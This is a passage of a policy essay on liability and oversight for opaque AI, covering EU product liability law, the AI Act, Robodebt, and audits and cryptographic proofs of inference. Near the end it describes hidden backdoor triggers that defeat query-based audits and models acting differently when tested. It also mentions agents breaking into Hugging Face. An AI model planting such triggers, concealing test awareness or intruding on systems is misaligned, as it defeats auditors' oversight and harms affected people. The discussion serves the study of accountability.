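| Less supervision | Looser tests; did the creator or user take care in designing, testing and monitoring it? | The creator or user bears the risk; was it reasonable to deploy it at all? |

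For a black box that acts alone, a court would ask whether harm was a foreseeable result of letting such a system act alone, instead of asking, as now, whether anyone could have foreseen the particular injury. In dangerous settings, such as medical procedures, Bathaee would hold the creator or user responsible for the system as an employer is for an employee, and he accepts that this amounts to strict liability. He rejects strict liability as a general solution, but his proposal would apply much the same rule to the insulin pump.

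### Courts have dealt with unexplained harm before

In *Byrne v Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what had made it fall. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and left the owner to prove otherwise. Employers have long been liable for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, whatever the employees were thinking. A 1985 European directive made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault.

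Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that courts routinely establish intent without reading minds, by inferring it from conduct, attributing one person's intent to another, or treating it as a useful fiction. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, share Bathaee's worry that intent tests could give AI users immunity, and would instead hold the people behind the AI to objective standards of conduct. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) bases liability on how responsibly each actor behaved given what it knew of the system's tendencies. If earlier complaints had shown that the pump tended to overdose people after evening exercise, its manufacturer would have had a duty to act on them, even though nobody could explain why it happened.

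These replies work well for deciding who should bear a loss, but less well where a law punishes a guilty mind or a claim requires proof of intent. Since the CFPB removed the effects test from its fair-lending rules, an American borrower whose lender uses an opaque model faces the problem Bathaee described. Her best evidence may be that the lender learned of the disparity and kept using the model. Bathaee suggests that blind reliance on a black box can be evidence of wilful blindness.

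### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, writes several such presumptions into law. It replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and software now counts as a product. The preamble, printed in full in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds that cloud software is included and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

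Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, so these rules do not make a publisher liable for an e-book that recommends a dangerous dose. If a chatbot recommends the same dose, courts will have to decide whether the software is defective or has merely supplied bad information.

Suppose the woman bought her pump in 2027, in a country that has put the directive into national law. The directive covers her injury, medical bills and lost wages. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It excludes claims for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, so the loan applicants and job candidates in earlier sections cannot use it.

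She can sue the pump's manufacturer, the software company that supplied the network, or both, and each can be liable for the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. She does not have to work out which company's mistake led to the dose, because the companies can divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form. She should ask for the dosing records, the test results, reports of similar incidents and the version of the network running that night. The directive does not make clear whether the company must also let her expert run the network on new inputs, which could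 be the most valuable evidence.

She must then prove that the pump was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court will presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The pump breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule that it must keep a log.
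- The injury resulted from an obvious malfunction, for which the preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle.

A dose ten times the normal maximum would probably be an obvious malfunction, but a dose that would have been correct after a large meal might not be. If the patient establishes a defect, the court will presume that it caused her injury, provided the injury is typical of such a defect, as a seizure is of an insulin overdose.

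A further presumption serves as a fallback in complex cases. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving them, even after disclosure, and shows that they are likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty. It also states that the claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics, or how they make causation harder to prove, for the court to accept that the difficulty exists.

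Statistics could help her show that a defect is likely. Suppose 10 in 10,000 comparable patients on ordinary pumps have a severe overnight low each year, compared with 30 in 10,000 on this one. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 20 of those 30 cases would not have happened with an ordinary pump. The chance that the pump caused her injury is then about two in three, which should count as likely, although many national courts normally require more. With 12 cases instead of 30, the chance would be one in six, and she would probably lose. The manufacturer could reply that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, or that its pump prevents more lows during the day than it causes at night. The court would then have to decide how safe the public can expect such a pump to be, which no explanation of the network could settle.

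The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If the log shows that she entered 90 grams of carbohydrate for a 9-gram snack, the dose may have been correct for the figure she gave, though the court could still ask whether the pump should have flagged the entry. Without such evidence, a company that does not understand its own network will struggle to show that something else caused the dose. The directive therefore shifts much of the risk that a system's action cannot be explained from the injured person to the manufacturer.

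A company has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A manufacturer cannot establish this merely by arguing that nobody understands neural networks, because ordinary testing can reveal a defect, such as an overdose, that nobody can explain. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

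Under these rules she still needs a lawyer and probably an expert, and national courts will have to decide what counts as "likely" and "excessive". But she has far less to prove than if she had to explain how the network calculated the dose.

### Is the new directive in force everywhere?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and some will miss the deadline. The German parliament passed its act in October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey from around mid-year, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

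If a country is late in writing an EU directive into national law, injured people generally cannot use the directive to sue a private party. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out because of the delay may have a claim against the state, but that would mean a second lawsuit.

The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. It allows some exceptions, including letting states deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft laws differ on that defence, on compensation for non-material harm and on disclosure. Claims over the same pump could therefore end differently in neighbouring countries.

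### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people sue anyone whose fault in developing or using an AI system had harmed them. Its goal, according to the recitals reproduced by EU Monitor, was to give these people the same protection as people harmed without AI. According to a Council of the EU paper, the disclosure rules would have covered only high-risk systems as defined in the AI Act, while the presumption of causation would also have covered other AI systems.

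Suppose an employer ignores the supplier's instructions and feeds its screening system only the first page of each CV. The system rejects a candidate whose experience is on the second page. Under the proposed directive, if national law gave her a claim, she would have had to prove the employer's breach, show that it had probably influenced the system's output, and show that the output had caused her loss. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the rejection unless the employer proved otherwise. She would have been excused from proving fault only if the employer had disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. Without the directive, she has to prove the link between the breach and the rejection under ordinary national rules.

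In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. However, the Act addresses only part of the problem, because it allows regulators to fine companies but gives injured people no general right to damages.

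The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the new law to cover testing and development as well. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive would not help such a company, because it compensates only natural persons and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

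### How the nearest human absorbs the blame

Suppose the pump had sent an alarm to a nurse, who dismissed it after dozens of false alarms that night. Suppose also that the software company had trained the network mostly on daytime readings, the manufacturer had set the alarm to go off too easily, and the clinic had given one nurse 200 patients to watch. Tschider stresses in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people make choices at every stage of an AI product, from selecting data to testing and tuning. But the nurse's choice is the easiest to find, because the log records her name and when she dismissed the alarm.

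Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, notes that most AI tools assist people instead of acting alone, including in medicine and driving. A negligence claim may therefore focus on the person who used the tool, who may have had no practical way to know which outputs were wrong.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the companies behind it, even if that human had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made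 serious mistakes, but Elish objects to judging those mistakes separately from the automated system that had been doing most of the flying.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her argument. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. US safety investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. They gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only one to receive a criminal penalty, even though investigators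 could explain much of what the software had done.

The Product Liability Directive offers some protection against this. A mistake by a third party, such as the nurse, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But the clinic could still dismiss the nurse. Bathaee's scale might make matters worse, because it treats supervised systems more leniently and so gives a company a reason to appoint a supervisor even if that person can do nothing useful. A court applying the scale should ask, as the Amsterdam court asked about Uber's reviewers, whether the supervisor had the information and authority to change the outcome.

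### Two scandals with rules that anyone could explain

The Dutch tax authority used a learning model to flag childcare benefit claims for checks, but a simple rule ruined families. Parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole allowance. If childcare cost €10,000 a year and the allowance covered €9,000, parents who could prove they had paid only €800 of their €1,000 share had to repay the entire €9,000. By early estimates, about 26,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

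Several forums had the chance to stop this earlier. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. The committee criticised the courts, and it criticised parliament for passing a law that left too little room for hardship. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority shares the state's immunity from prosecution.

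Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what she had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose she earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation would show her earning A$500 a fortnight while she was reporting nothing. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The Product Liability Directive instead eases the burden of proof on the person who has less information.

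According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, and that the proposal put to cabinet the next year did not mention this. In rulings in 2017, a tribunal member found that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, the rulings were not published, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

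The victims' first class action settled for A$112 million in addition to refunds. The judge who approved the settlement had seen little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, so he thought it was more likely a massive blunder than a deliberate wrong. The royal commission later uncovered such evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims a further A$475 million.

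## Can a system be overseen without being explained?

An official could have discovered that Robodebt's formula was wrong without an explanation of it, by comparing the calculated fortnightly incomes of a few hundred claimants with their payslips and counting the mismatches. A regulator can test a deep network in much the same way, by running it on cases with known answers. Some lawyers and philosophers think that such tests, backed by good records, can serve most of the purposes for which others want explanations.

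### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The usual comparison is with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients improved.

Treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who weren't.

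Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that regulators should treat a diagnostic network like a drug. They would allow it only for tasks it has been tested on, compare it with what doctors already do, and test it again as patients and treatments change. Some of them call a preference for readable but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so a very accurate black box may do less good than a slightly worse model that doctors use well. A trial can settle that disagreement for a particular system if it measures how doctors perform with the system, not just how the system performs alone. The Swedish breast-screening trial did this, and the radiologists did better with an opaque network. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate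 found the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general.

A test shows only how well a system does the task that was tested. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death correctly predicted their outcomes under the usual care, which included intensive treatment. A hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than the usual care. It would have been dangerous only if the hospital had used it to decide who could do without that care.

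The comparison with medicine is weaker for decisions such as lending. In a drug trial, researchers follow both patients who receive the drug and patients who don't, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank's model approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 400 of those borrowers default. The model was right about 95% of the borrowers, but the 2,000 people it refused might include 200 good customers or 1,500. To find out, the bank could lend to 100 of them chosen at random. If 60 repaid, it could estimate that about 1,200 of the 2,000 would have repaid. Few banks will want to make 40 bad loans to learn this, so a regulator that relies on testing may have to require such a trial.

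### What administrative law asks of an agency

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that American law already allows government agencies to use models that nobody can fully explain. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what the government holds and does, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to give reasons. A model's opacity mainly affects reasoned transparency, and they think the law's demand for reasons is modest enough for an agency to meet.

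Suppose an agency used a network to decide who qualified for disability benefits. Someone could challenge the agency in three ways:

- Under substantive due process, a court asks whether any legitimate reason could support the policy. The agency would only have to disclose what the network predicts and what its training optimised.
- Under procedural due process, which protects people in individual cases, the agency would also have to give the claimant the data it held about her, the network's error rate on test cases, and evidence that the program ran correctly.
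- Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious". The agency would have to justify its design choices, including trade-offs such as how many wrongful refusals it accepts to avoid a wrongful award, and show that the network achieves its purpose. If it adopted the network by making a general rule, it would also have to answer significant public comments.

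None of these requires an account of how the network turned one claimant's file into a refusal. Courts do not examine officials' minds either, and they tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions. Coglianese and Lehr compare the network to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food too warm must show that her thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly, and the same kind of evidence should be enough for an algorithm.

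The thermometer is a good comparison for the inspector because the food rule is about temperature, and the owner can check the reading with a second thermometer. A disability score predicts whether this woman can work, which is the legal question. No second instrument can check the score, so she has to argue from medical evidence, and she will argue better if she knows which evidence counted against her. Coglianese and Lehr are more convincing on whether an agency may adopt a network at all than on what it owes someone who says the network is wrong about her.

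Their argument also assumes that agencies have done the testing. Brauneis and Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, agree that the public rarely needs a vendor's secret code, but insist that governments must create records of what an algorithm is for and how they put it into use and validated it. Many governments have not done this. For instance, the Dutch government bodies that did not know whether their AI systems were meeting expectations could not pass the second or third test.

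### Proving that everyone got the same rule

For evidence that a program ran correctly, Coglianese and Lehr point to a method from Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*. It lets a decision-maker prove that it applied one fixed rule to everybody while keeping the rule secret. A bank would proceed in four steps:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank runs its rule and a secret random key through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, called a commitment, and publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the rule, and the bank cannot feasibly find a different rule that fits the same string. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a document in a sealed envelope.
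2. When the bank decides on an application, it makes two more commitments, one to the applicant's data and one to the result.
3. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the result in the third. Anyone can check the proof without opening the envelopes.
4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the bank to open them and can confirm that the contents match what the bank published.

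Many proofs of the kind used in the third step rely on a fairly simple idea. A program writes every step of the calculation as an equation and combines the equations using random numbers that the bank could not predict. If any step is false, the combined equation almost certainly fails to balance. In one recent system, a false proof has about a one in 10³¹ chance of passing a round of checks.

The bank's two-unit network scores applicants as h1 − 2·h2. If an employee who disliked the refused applicant had changed the −2 to −3 for her application alone, the bank could not have produced a valid proof against its published commitment. The proof works equally well for a network with billions of weights, because checking the arithmetic doesn't require knowing what the weights mean.

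Kroll and colleagues also deal with rules that involve chance, such as the American diversity visa lottery or a random selection of tax returns for audit. A corrupt official could rerun the draw until a friend won, and each draw would look legitimate. They propose deriving all the random numbers from one starting number that nobody controls. To produce it, the agency could commit to a number in advance and combine it with one that the applicant writes on her form and one from a trusted outside source. Anyone with those three numbers could then repeat the draw.

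These techniques prove procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to each person. They do not prove that the rule is fair or that the data are right. If the bank's rule deducted two points from every woman, each proof would still be valid. The bank could also prove that it followed its rule in refusing a woman whose recorded debt was €20,000, even if she actually owed €12,000. She would discover the error only if the bank opened the second envelope for her, which it can do without revealing the rule.

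A bank can also prove that its scoring system has particular properties, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded sex were different. This would be useful evidence that the bank did not discriminate directly, but it would not show whether her occupation or shopping habits had served as a substitute for her sex. Somebody still has to decide which properties the law requires and express them precisely enough for a program to check.

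### What proofs cost for neural networks

When Kroll and colleagues wrote, such proofs were too slow for large networks. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces the progress since then. An early system called zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters, and a later one took 2.2 seconds for the same type of model. The first system to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters needed just under 15 minutes. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that even for a small language model, an earlier system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1,560 times as long as the same machine took to process them.

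Two systems published in November 2026 reduced this overhead to less than 100 times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times relative to running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it proved a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents.

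At that price, an employer that used a language model to screen 100,000 job applications of this length could prove every result for about $6,400. For the smaller models that lenders typically use, the cost should be lower still. Expense is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out such proofs for important decisions, although both systems have limits that matter in law:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
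|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | About 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 32 billion parameters |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens at a time | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply, including where it stops |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | 106 to 477 mebibytes |

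One token may be enough for a model that answers only "invite" or "reject", but not for one that writes an assessment. Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the result can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds them, so there is no single exact calculation to prove. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. An employer would have to use the whole-number version for its decisions, and an auditor would have to test that version.

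Proofs make the case for testing much stronger. At present, an auditor who tests a model in March cannot tell whether the company is still using it in June. If the company commits to the model before the audit and attaches proofs to its later decisions, anyone can check that the decisions came from the model the auditor tested. For a language model, the company would also have to commit to the instructions it gives the model, because an instruction such as "prefer candidates without career breaks" could change the results without changing the model's weights.

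### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on testing and records. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and few of them depend on knowing why a network gave a particular output.

| Requirement | What it involves | Does anyone have to understand the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | No, though knowing the cause of a fault helps to fix it |
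| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | No |
| Technical documentation | Describe the system's general logic, design choices, data and test results | The design, but not each output |
| Logs | Record events automatically while the system runs | No |
| Transparency to deployers | Supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | Partly |
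| Human oversight | Let the people in charge understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it | Partly |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | No |

The two entries marked "partly" are debatable. A radiologist can understand a network's limits by learning from tests that it misses more tumours in dense breast tissue. Interpreting an output could mean knowing that a score of 0.8 corresponds to cancer in 80% of past cases, or knowing what in this image produced the score. The Act mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, and requires information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable". This supports the reading Busuioc and colleagues warned about, that test results and instructions are enough. The Act addresses particular decisions mainly in Article 86,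 which gives individuals a right to an explanation.

Without logs, an investigator may be unable to rerun a disputed decision. The Act generally requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, so if a job applicant learns after eight months that a program rejected her, the employer may have already deleted the logs.

None of these requirements applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment also reduces the requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection and simplifies documentation for small companies. It also lets organisations process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect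 and correct bias. This helps testing, because directly measuring whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it.

Late technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, and leaves the detail to standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Commission asked for these by April 2025, but the first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, began only in October 2025. At that time, the two bodies were aiming to finish the main standards by late 2026. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards will therefore largely determine how much testing the law requires in practice, and engineers from the affected companies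 help to write them.

### What auditors can find with different kinds of access

An auditor with query access can submit inputs and see the outputs. Kroll and colleagues call this the least powerful way to examine software. Suppose a program refuses anyone born on 29 February who lives in one particular postcode out of 4,000. About one in 5.8 million random test applications would trigger the rule, but someone reading the code could find it within minutes.

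A neural network has no line of code that states the rule behind a decision. But an auditor who has the weights can work out which changes to an application to test first, instead of guessing, and can suppress internal features. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need this kind of access, along with documents about how the developer built the system.

A dishonest developer can defeat an audit that relies on queries. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a hidden trigger in a model that lets anyone with a secret key flip the result by slightly changing an application. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no auditor could feasibly make enough queries to find an input on which the altered model differed from an honest one. For some simple types of model, the researchers could hide the trigger even from people who had the weights. An auditor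 would then need to supervise the training or repeat it.

Oversight sometimes depends more on access to records than on access to the model. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the program to predict the cost of care, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients with the same illnesses. Querying the program alone would not have revealed the bias, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem because they had patients' medical records and knew what the developer had chosen to predict. They estimated that correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

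Giving auditors full access to every system would be expensive, and Krafft and colleagues sensibly argue that oversight should be stricter where the risk is greater. A shop's product recommendations may need no audit. For a system that decides who receives medical care, an auditor should have the model's weights, the training records and data on what happened to the patients.

### What a good test result leaves open

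Suppose a benefits agency's network decides 100,000 claims a year and an accurate audit finds that it is right 97% of the time. The agency still makes 3,000 wrong decisions a year, and a refused claimant cannot learn from the audit whether hers is one of them. The average would also barely reflect poor performance on a rare illness. If 200 claimants had the illness and the network got 40% of their claims wrong, they would account for only 80 of the 3,000 errors. A refused claimant needs to see her data, submit evidence and reach an official who can change the decision, however accurate the network is on average.

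Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. If a system fails with probability p, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a year could fail about 1,000 times.

Test results predict how a system will perform only if future cases resemble the tests, and often they don't. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues examined a model from the software company Epic that hundreds of American hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, it performed substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

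Systems can also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this, but a language model may do it without being programmed to. Using a tool that reads a model's internal numbers, Anthropic found signs that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. This is a good reason to examine the inside of a model even if nobody can fully explain it, because an auditor who found evidence that the model had recognised the test would have reason to distrust the result.

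The Michigan researchers did not work for Epic, but many auditors depend on the companies they examine. Under New York City's hiring law, the employer or its supplier chooses and pays the auditor. The AI Act requires no outside assessor for hiring, credit and benefits systems; providers certify their own compliance. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to choose tests the company is likely to pass, and a company can refuse the access an auditor would need to find a fault.

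Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A regulator could do the same for AI by charging providers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests. It would also have to specify what the auditors can see, because an independent auditor who could only query the hospital program could still miss what was wrong with it.
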